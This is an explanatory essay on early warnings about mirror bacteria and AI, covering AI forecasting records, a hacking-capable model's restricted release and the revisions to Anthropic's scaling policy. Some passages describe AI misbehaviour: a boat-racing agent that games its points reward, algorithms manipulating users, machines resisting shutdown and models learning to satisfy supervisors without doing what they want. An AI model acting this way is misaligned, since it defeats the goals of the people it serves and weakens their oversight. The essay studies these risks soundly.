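Handedness matters because how biological molecules interact depends largely on their shape. For example, mirror-image glucose tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories, because it doesn't fit the enzymes we use to break glucose down.

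A mirror bacterium would be a cell with all of these molecules reversed. Its parts would fit together as well as an ordinary bacterium's, so in principle it would live and divide normally. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and the molecules would all have to be reversed at once.

The danger is that immune systems might not detect or clear mirror bacteria. An animal's immune system recognises bacteria partly by the shape of molecules on their surface. Immune cells then cut the bacteria's proteins into fragments and display them to other cells, which helps the body make antibodies. In experiments, single mirror proteins have resisted this cutting and often failed to trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often cross small breaks in the skin and gut, and healthy animals clear them. If an animal could not clear mirror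 bacteria, they might multiply in its tissues even though they had never adapted to that species. The same might be true of other animals and of plants.

Outside the body, viruses called phages kill large numbers of bacteria, but a phage needs a bacterium's machinery to reproduce and could not use machinery of the opposite handedness. Many of the larger microbes that eat bacteria might also be unable to digest mirror ones. However, mirror bacteria would struggle to digest most of the food around them and would have to depend mainly on simple nutrients that have no handedness. Biologists disagree about how well they would compete.

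### The December 2024 warning

People had noticed the danger of mirror life long before 2024. In *Opening remarks* to a scientific workshop, Smith (2025) recalled a 1992 letter in *Science* warning that mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from ordinary life, and a similar remark in *Wired* in 2010. Neither had much effect. As late as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work.

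The 2024 warning was harder to ignore. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared in Science with a separate 299-page technical report. Its 38 signers worked in nine countries, according to the World Health Organization's list, and included specialists in immunology, ecology and biosecurity. Two of them, writing in Think Global Health, counted two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies in the group. Most had at first doubted that the risk was serious, and some were giving up their own long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria. That makes their conclusion more persuasive than a warning from people who had always opposed the work.

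They judged the capability to be at least a decade away, probably ten to thirty years. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates the cost at about half a billion dollars. In *The story of mirror life* (2025), the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, one of the signers, thinks it is probably quite some way off, and the estimates range from ten to fifty years. He added, "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?" At Kurzweil's five to eight years per technology generation, ten to thirty years is between one and six generations. But one method of reading DNA dominated biology from the late 1970s until about 2005, and by that measure even thirty years is only about one generation.

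These dates are rough. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by RAND, still gave a range of ten to thirty years in November 2026, almost two years after the warning. If the original estimate had been a forecast of particular years, the range should have fallen to about eight to twenty-eight by then. The estimate is better read as a judgement that several hard problems remain and that nobody knows how long they will take.

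Adamala and colleagues asked for these things:

- Nobody should create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms, even ones designed to die outside the laboratory, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.
- Authorities should not permit research with that aim, and funders should announce that they won't pay for it.
- Governments should also prevent people from making a complete set of mirror genes or mirror proteins, and consider monitoring sales of some materials.
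- Scientists should study the risk and possible defences without making mirror bacteria.

They recommended no new restrictions on mirror molecules made for other purposes, or on most research into building ordinary cells from non-living parts.

The first request rules out the method that had worked at Asilomar. The 1976 guidelines relied on weakened bacteria, but Adamala and colleagues argue that once a weakened mirror bacterium existed, someone could remove its weaknesses with comparatively little effort. An escape would also have different consequences. The ten survivors of a spill in 1976 would have been ordinary gut bacteria with an extra gene, surrounded by predators and competitors. Ten surviving mirror bacteria might have few natural enemies, and the signers doubt that any medicine or engineered phage could reverse their spread through the world's ecosystems. Berg's generation could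 begin cautiously and learn from experience, but the first accident with mirror bacteria might cause permanent harm.

### The objections

Some scientists think mirror bacteria would be weak. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, said they would compete poorly with natural life and that the alarm came far too early. He compared it to worrying about the transistor because of crimes that computers would make possible decades later. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* reports that the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall called the concerns "very theoretical" and thought bans on research and funding premature. It also cites two founders or executives of companies that develop mirror-molecule drugs, who thought the danger overstated or the restrictions too early. Their work gives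 them an interest in avoiding restrictions, as it does anyone who knows the chemistry well enough to work on it.

The fullest reply is by Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules. He first disputes how close anyone is to making a mirror cell. His group has been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, and is still years from success. A living mirror cell would need hundreds or thousands of different components working together, and biologists cannot yet assemble even an ordinary self-copying cell from parts taken out of living ones.

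He also doubts that the immune system would miss mirror bacteria as completely as the signers fear. Bacteria carry complex sugars called glycans on their surfaces, and natural glycans vary more in handedness than proteins or DNA do. A mirror bacterium's glycans might therefore resemble natural ones closely enough to provoke a strong immune response, even if its proteins did not. This is a good objection because existing experiments tested mirror molecules one at a time, and a whole cell presents many at once. It does not show that the response would be strong enough to clear an infection.

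Zhu's larger concern is the effect on useful research. Enzymes break down mirror molecules very slowly, so drugs made from them can last much longer in the body. Companies and universities are developing dozens of candidate drugs for cancer and other diseases. The molecules might also store information or help to break down plastic. He argues that if such a distant possibility justified a moratorium, many other dangers in biology, chemistry and computing would too.

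That last argument is too broad, because most distant dangers don't combine irreversible damage with a product that hardly anyone needs. Zhu himself supports preventing the creation of anything, of either handedness, that could endanger health or the environment. He and the signers disagree mainly about how much of the preceding research prevention should cover and when it should begin.

Zhu suggests waiting until someone first assembles an ordinary self-copying cell from parts taken out of living cells. Making the mirror version would be much harder, so he expects governments would still have time to write rules. The biological weapons treaty took about six years from Britain's first draft in 1969 to its entry into force. If an agreement on mirror life took as long, Zhu's plan would be safe only if the mirror cell came more than six years after the ordinary one. He may well be right that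 there would be enough time, but he doesn't estimate the gap. The signers also think much of what people learn from building the ordinary cell would apply to the mirror one.

### The response through 2026

The warning most quickly affected the scientists most likely to build mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had once hoped to build them, reported that almost everyone in the small community interested in such cells had agreed not to make them. Nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met in Paris in June 2025, and many of them thought self-regulation would not be enough, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

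Funders acted next. Ireland reports that several in the United States have said they will not support the creation of mirror life. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to a list of subjects with potential for misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but the major scientific bodies had not adopted one by February 2026. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found this disappointing because the minimum request was that nobody do research aimed directly at making mirror life.

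The US National Academies held a two-day workshop in September 2025. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that eleven of the warning's signers advise, paid for it. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) nevertheless records one member of the planning committee who thought it premature to choose measures for reducing the risk, and others who wanted much better evidence on how mirror cells would fare in nature. Ellington, who had been sceptical in December 2024, suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line where research should stop, though he may still have thought the original alarm exaggerated.

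International bodies have mostly sided with the signers on mirror organisms. The World Health Organization judges in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and offers few benefits that chemists could not provide in other ways. It does not regard mirror molecules as a focus of concern. Imperiale and colleagues drew the same line between mirror life and mirror molecules, using a risk-benefit method they had developed for experiments on dangerous viruses. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in a brief published by United Nations University, calls for policy well before mirror life becomes feasible. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that the adviser Gérard Escher argued at a panel in Geneva for a few narrow red lines instead of a framework that tried to anticipate every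 danger. Baltimore and the other organisers had made much the same choice in 1975.

Researchers have also begun to test the disputed claims. Computer simulations at Fady's centre suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. The evidence on the immune system is weaker, and Fady regards it as the next major thing to check. The centre has listed experiments that could help, supported by grants, none of which needs technology that would bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. Nield (November 2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* on a possible way to detect mirror organisms, which would be useful if prevention failed.

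### Acting a decade or more ahead

Scientists can agree to restrictions more easily when they have little to lose. In 1974 laboratories were competing to use recombinant DNA, and the pause kept them from experiments they could have done immediately. In 2024 there were no mirror bacteria, no factories for making them and no patients who depended on them. The signers could therefore ask for a complete ban on mirror organisms while letting nearly every existing laboratory continue its work. Collingridge's dilemma is also unusually mild here, because the harm depends on known facts about molecular shape, and scientists can study much of it using molecules that already exist.

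A ban on creating the organism also fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Governments can lift the ban if experiments show that ordinary immune systems deal with mirror cells easily, and the world will have lost a few years of research with limited uses. If they delay a ban and mirror cells prove dangerous, they may be unable to undo the damage.

Nobody needs to know the probability of disaster to justify the ban, because under Rees's insurance rule even a very small probability justifies a precaution that requires giving up almost nothing. Anyone deciding how much to spend on molecular assemblers in 2003 was in a much worse position.

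But a long horizon means that the agreement has to last, whereas the 1974 pause needed to hold for only seven months. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that some laboratory or government starts a serious attempt to build a mirror bacterium, the chance that nobody has started after *n* years is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82 per cent after ten years and 55 per cent after thirty. The true annual figure could be much lower or higher than 2 per cent, but it is likely to rise as the work gets cheaper. If the estimated cost of half a billion dollars fell as fast as the cost of solar modules has, it would be about $25 million in thirty years. A voluntary promise among today's specialists can work well for the first few years, but it can't bind their successors or a government that wants a weapon, which is presumably why Adamala told reporters she would like a treaty.

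Early action also makes it harder to get governments interested. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many of the people she consults feel it is too early, and she asks them what signs would show that it no longer was. The question is useful because, without such signs, people can keep saying it is too early until it is too late. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes agreeing in advance on points at which researchers must stop and reconsider.

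Publicity also has risks, since a long public report on whether mirror bacteria are feasible may give ideas to someone who wants to make them. Secrecy would probably have been worse, because the signers needed many laboratories in many countries to agree, and Szilard's attempt to arrange a quiet agreement among physicists had broken down within weeks. Headlines have also overstated the warning. Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out widespread lethal infections, which is a much weaker claim than predicting the end of humanity. Nordmann's complaint about scarce attention applies as well, because the immunologists and ecologists at these meetings could have been working on existing diseases.

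These drawbacks are largest for the mirror ribosome. In Undark's *Reflecting on the Risks of 'Mirror Life'* (2025), one of the signers expects that researchers could build one within a decade and use it to make protein drugs efficiently without any living mirror bacteria, but asks whether it would also be a step towards a mirror cell. Zhu thinks it would drastically speed up drug discovery. Fady would rather nobody built one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. WHO notes that some scientists already think nobody should build one.

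The probability does matter for the mirror ribosome. Banning it could deprive patients of useful drugs, and allowing it could remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium, which would be much worse. The decision may be due many years before a mirror bacterium is possible, so experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules are worth funding now.

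## Artificial intelligence: early warnings and forecasts

The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria were looking ten to thirty years ahead. Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) began much earlier in the technology's life. In 1951, when only a handful of electronic computers existed, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, told British radio listeners that machines might one day take control. Researchers have since made many forecasts about AI with specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare some of the forecasts with what happened.

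### Turing, Wiener and Good

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, argued that machines able to think would soon overtake people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He expected them to take control at some stage but did not say when. In another BBC talk that year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years, a range too broad to be useful for planning.

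Turing had made a more precise forecast in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought that in about fifty years a computer with a memory of about a billion binary digits would imitate a person well enough that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling which was which. He was right about the memory, since an ordinary home computer had roughly that much by 2000, but the software took much longer. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran five-minute tests in which interrogators facing GPT-4.5 correctly identified the human only 27 per cent of the time.

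Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, explained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) how people might lose control of machines. He argued, against the common belief, that a machine can do more than its makers have put into it. Programs that learned to play draughts could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. Wiener also pointed out that an operator who can switch a machine off must still understand what it is doing in time to stop it, and the machine may finish acting before then.

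Wiener also worried that machines would follow their instructions literally. If an owner programmes a bottle factory for maximum output, it may bankrupt him with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points and destroy the country it was defending. People therefore had to be sure that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they wanted. Wiener did not say when these dangers would arise. He mentioned that friends expected machines to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but declined to predict a date himself because he was not a chess expert.

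The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, added the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good argued that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

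Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He also guessed much of the design correctly, expecting a very large artificial neural network that learned through positive and negative reinforcement and was highly skilled with language. He was wrong to suggest connecting the neurons by miniature radio. He opened his paper by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998 that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

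| Forecast | Made | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine passes Turing's five-minute test | 1950 | About 2000 | Clearly passed by 2025 |
| Master-level chess (Wiener's friends) | 1959 | 1969–1984 | The computer Belle reached it in 1983 |
| Large computers run at a billion pulses a second (Good) | 1964 | By 1980 | About 2000 |
| An ultraintelligent machine (Good) | 1964 | More likely than not by 2000 | Not by December 2026 |

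All three men described mechanisms that researchers still take seriously, though Good's central date was wrong and Turing's was about 25 years too early. Some early opinion was less optimistic about dates. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) mentions a 1972 poll in which most people at a London lecture series said, correctly, that human-level machine intelligence was at least fifty years away.

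### Overpopulation on Mars

In February 2015 a reporter asked Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, about the danger of superintelligent machines. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng replied that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be crowded and polluted in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He was more worried about machines displacing workers. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison the following year.

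Ng based his forecast of a long wait on machine translation. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they were much worse than human translators. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He was right that these systems learned less efficiently than people, and today's models still learn from far more text than a person does. But the transformer, a new neural network design, appeared only two years later, and models built on it translate well despite this inefficiency.

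Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Ng in the 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that the time needed to prepare for a risk matters as well as when it will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work. Russell also thought Ng's comparison with Mars was misleading, because nobody was moving billions of people there, while companies were spending heavily on more capable AI. He compared AI development to planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

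This argument deals well with the claim that the danger is too distant, but less well with Ng's other point, that he did not know how to work on it productively. Engineers facing an asteroid can calculate its orbit and mass, but in 2015 nobody knew what an advanced AI system would look like. Russell answered that one fault was already visible. Designers gave machines fixed objectives, as Wiener had feared, and social media algorithms built to maximise clicks had learned to manipulate their users. If he was right, researchers could study the fault in existing systems without waiting for a superintelligent one.

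### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace, who wrote the case study of Szilard, has also led three large surveys of AI researchers. The 2016 survey received 352 responses from people who had published at two leading conferences. The third, in October 2023, received 2,778 responses from people who had published in six conferences and journals, about 15 per cent of those contacted (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

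The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone chose to use them. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of this, and the others gave probabilities for fixed dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. If one person gives an event a 90 per cent chance of happening by 2040 and another gives it 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, which neither of them believes.

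| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance machines can do every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance machines can do every occupation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance machines can do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The even-chance date for all tasks moved one year between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years in about fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. A separate 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), put the even-chance date at 2060, so there was little sign of movement before these releases. Researchers seem to have changed their minds after seeing the products, which makes their forecasts less useful as early warnings.

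The question's wording affected the forecasts even more than the new products did. In 2023, people who were given probabilities and asked for years put the even chance 17 years away, while those given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The 69-year gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is stranger, because anything that can do every task can presumably do every job. A planner who used only one version of the question could have been badly misled about how much researchers agree.

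The survey also asked about 39 narrower achievements, and some of those forecasts already look far too cautious. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, by 2050, but AI solved one in less than three. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, using about 10,000 AI agents over 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November. Respondents had expected AI to be able to physically wire a new house in 17 years, ten years before it could solve such a mathematical problem.

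Grace and colleagues also asked about Russell's argument that machines may do what people ask for instead of what they want. More than half of those asked called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they generally did not think it more valuable to work on now than other AI problems. Many researchers in 2023 evidently accepted Russell's concern but agreed with Ng about its priority.

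### Cotra's estimate from computing power

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid relying on researchers' impressions. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) asked when someone could afford enough computing to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The method had three steps:

1. Estimate how many calculations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, by comparison with biology. A human brain might perform the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a person reaches adulthood in roughly a billion seconds, which gives 10²⁴. Repeating all the work of evolution would take about 10⁴¹. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how the training needs of neural networks grow with their size.
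2. Reduce the requirement each year as algorithms improve.
3. Find the year when falling prices and growing budgets make the remaining calculations affordable.

Cotra's central estimate was an even chance by about 2050. The range of inputs was enormous, because 10⁴¹ is a hundred thousand trillion times 10²⁴, but exponential growth turns large errors in the requirement into moderate errors in the date. Suppose, roughly as Cotra did, that better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, the price of computing halves in the same time, and budgets double every two years. Affordable training then grows by

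1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3 doublings a year.

A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so if the requirement is ten times larger than expected, the date slips by only about two and a half years, or about four years if budgets stop growing.

The date is also sensitive to the growth rates. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress had halved the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months. Using that figure in the formula raises the total to 2.4 doublings a year, or a tenfold increase about every 17 months. In 2022, Cotra brought the central date forward to about 2040, citing faster progress among other reasons.

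Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected in 2021 that the brain's computing power is a poor guide to when people will work out how to build an intelligent machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to suggest that supercomputers would match the brain by 2010. Kurzweil's 2045 date has much the same problem, since even a good forecast of computing costs doesn't show how much computing power an intelligent machine needs. Cotra's estimate was better than a single guess because it showed the uncertainty about that amount, and readers who disagreed with one input could change it and see how the date moved.

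### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped found, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other large risks. They forecast alone, then in teams, and tried to persuade one another with written arguments. Most of the debate about the coming century had little effect on their forecasts. At the end, the median expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

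Nobody can check those figures yet, but the tournament also included questions about the near future. One was whether by 2025 an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.3 per cent, and the experts' was 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their models had solved five of that year's six problems, which was enough for gold.

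An event with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so this result alone does not prove the forecasters wrong. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both groups also underestimated progress on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters had learned mostly by forecasting politics, where expecting little change usually works well over a year or two. That habit may have hurt their AI forecasts, though the experts were surprised too.

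We can't tell from the olympiad result or the tests whether 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent is the better estimate of extinction risk, because that also depends on whether people can control capable systems. But anyone who held the lower figure because advanced AI seemed distant now has a reason to raise it.

### The newest forecasts

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. In the eighth, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast when AI would outperform very good professionals at almost all their non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that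 most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. If it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The headline date of 2050 leaves out the 20 per cent chance that the forecast event doesn't happen this century. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the probability conditional on the event happening this century reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent. The experts' conditional forecast passes 50 per cent in 2050 and 75 per cent in 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 per cent in about 2057.

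Other forecasters expect much faster progress. In a survey at the start of 2025, the median forecast for when AI would beat people at every mental task was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that these respondents were about right on 2025 test scores and underestimated AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Their accuracy on test scores is a reason to consider their longer-term forecast, but forecasters can predict a year of test scores well and still misjudge what remains to be done by 2030.

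As of December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the leading laboratories' code and have solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In the spring, the panel's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. The models may still succeed less than 80 per cent of the time, but both dates now look late. The panel also gave its 2050 date before any of the year's major mathematical results.

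### Seven months ahead of trend

AI developers pay particular attention to dangerous capabilities, meaning things a technology can do that would allow severe harm. One is finding and exploiting software flaws without help. Exploiting a flaw means writing code that uses it, for instance to take over the computer. Defenders benefit most from finding flaws, because they can then fix them, while an attacker must also exploit them.

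In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software first. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical improvement in finding them was unclear.

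A different measure gives a similar result. When the panel's survey opened, the longest software task a model could complete 80 per cent of the time took a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May the testing organisation METR added a result for Mythos Preview of 3 hours and 6 minutes. At the pace the median expert expected, models would have reached that level around the start of December.

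Seven months is a small error compared with Turing's or Good's, but it can be large compared with the time available to prepare. If a hospital group needed six months to update all its computers and expected dangerous hacking tools in November, as the trend suggests, it would plan to start in May. If the tools arrived in April, the group would be exposed until November. A new family of AI models now replaces the last in about a year, so the seven-month error was more than half a technology generation.

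Anthropic's restriction reduced the harm by giving defenders a head start, but it lasted only two months. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Two months is enough time to fix many important programs, but not to replace old medical equipment or factory controllers whose makers no longer supply updates.

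People had foreseen this kind of harm, however. In 2016, the US defence research agency held a contest in which computers found, exploited and patched flaws without human help. Two years later, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 26 researchers looked about five years ahead and expected AI to make cyberattacks cheaper and more common. The developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they test for and respond to dangerous capabilities, had also covered hacking since 2023. The direction of progress was therefore clear about eight years in advance, but the level AI reached in April 2026 was clear only months ahead at best.

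Warnings that machines could escape human control or pursue the wrong objective came more than sixty years early. Any machine that acts quickly and pursues a goal could pose these dangers, so Norbert Wiener could describe them without knowing what the machine would be made of. By contrast, how well a particular AI model exploits software depends on details that even its developers learn by testing it.

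### From warnings to safety research

The early warnings led to very little safety research for about forty years. Turing proposed no protection, Wiener asked scientists to use their imagination, and Good hoped an ultraintelligent machine would explain how to control it. Researchers had no way to test a remedy until capable learning systems existed.

MIRI began work without such systems in 2000, under another name, and spent much of the next two decades on the mathematics of idealised reasoning machines. The work clarified some problems, such as why a machine with a goal might resist being switched off, but developers have used little of it in their language models. In January 2024 MIRI said it no longer expected such research to succeed in time and would concentrate on persuading governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. Its experience supports Ng's doubt about whether anyone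 could work productively so far ahead.

Work on existing systems went better. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. This was Wiener's bottle factory in miniature. The next year, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a partial remedy in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which lets people show what they want when they can't write it down:

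1. The system tries a task, and a person watches two short clips and chooses the better one.
2. A second model learns to give each clip a score, *r*, that predicts these choices. The predicted chance that the person prefers clip A to clip B is e^(*r*<sub>A</sub>)/(e^(*r*<sub>A</sub>) + e^(*r*<sub>B</sub>)), so a clip that scores one point higher should win about 73 per cent of the time.
3. The system practises to raise its score, and the person judges new clips.

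A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices that a person made in less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues cited Russell and others on machines with the wrong goals, and Russell often quotes Wiener, so their work has a traceable connection to Wiener's 1960 warning. In 2022, OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT.

So people produced usable safety work before the systems that needed it existed, but only about five years before, and by experimenting on simpler systems of the same general kind. Ng had called such work unproductive two years before the paper appeared. He could reply that this safety work was ordinary engineering, and it certainly had commercial value. It made language models pleasant to use, which probably also drew more money into building stronger ones and left less time for other safety work.

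The method also has a serious limit. It trains a model to produce what people approve of, so it works only as well as people can judge the results. Anyone can see whether a robot has done a backflip, but when a model writes more code than its supervisors can read, it may learn to satisfy them without doing what they want. They may not find out in time to correct it.

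## AI safety policies that plan one model ahead

AI developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and some protections take longer to build than the model does. Since 2023 the leading companies have tried to manage this with safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and made planning over a short horizon one of its principles. It has since revised the policy eight times, so outsiders have an unusually good record of what happens to a plan that looks one step ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks also became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

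### Thresholds, tests and protections

A safety framework has three main parts:

- **Capability thresholds** describe what a model would have to do to become dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds is significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use catastrophic chemical or biological weapons.
- **Tests** estimate whether a model has reached a threshold. For weapons, the question is how much more people can do with the model than with search engines and textbooks.
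- **Required protections** are what the company should have in place by then. Some prevent misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Others prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run the model without filters.

The tests have to give a warning while there is still time to act on it. Anthropic originally wanted a sixfold margin between a model that set off a warning and one that was dangerous, measured in effective computing, which counts better training methods as well as more chips. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive said that the computing available for AI was growing eightfold a year (Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts

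12 × ln 6 / ln 8 ≈ 10 months.

If the company tests every three months, it might notice the warning only seven months before the danger arrives, and better training methods would shorten that time further. Seven months may be enough to train a new filter, but probably not to secure a data centre against a foreign intelligence service.

### The policy of 2023

Anthropic (2023) based its *Responsible Scaling Policy* loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed its existing models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) and defined the dangerous capabilities and protections for ASL-3. It left ASL-4 and above undefined because any definitions written then "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". Biologists can write rules for the highest biosafety level because the pathogens already exist, but nobody had built the AI systems that ASL-4 and above would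 cover.

Anthropic instead promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, and to do the same at each later level. It also promised to pause training or delay release whenever a model's capabilities exceeded what its protections could handle. Defining the next tests early would keep the company planning one level ahead, and the pause would cover cases where that was not far enough.

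The policy's one rough timing forecast was good. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to become relevant "in the next year or two", and it first applied them 20 months after that forecast, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The filters were ready, but the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

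### What Anthropic kept and what it dropped

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the revisions. This table follows the main commitments about future models.

| Commitment in 2023 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Protect ASL-3 models before releasing them | Kept it in May 2025, but eight days earlier removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard |
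| Use prespecified tests with a sixfold margin | Replaced them in October 2024 with a duty to argue that a model is far enough below each threshold |
| Test at least every three months | Extended the interval to six months in October 2024; since February 2026, has promised a public risk report every three to six months |
| Define the next level's tests before training models at the current level | Dropped it in March 2025 |
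| Pause if protections are not ready | Replaced it in February 2026 with narrower conditions |

Anthropic dropped its promise to have the next level's tests ready less than two months before it released its first ASL-3 model. It explained that a model may be close to one dangerous capability threshold and far below another. That is a good reason to stop grouping capabilities into levels, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't have promised to prepare tests for each capability one step ahead. The same revision added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, so the company was still looking ahead, but it no longer had to prepare the tests in advance.

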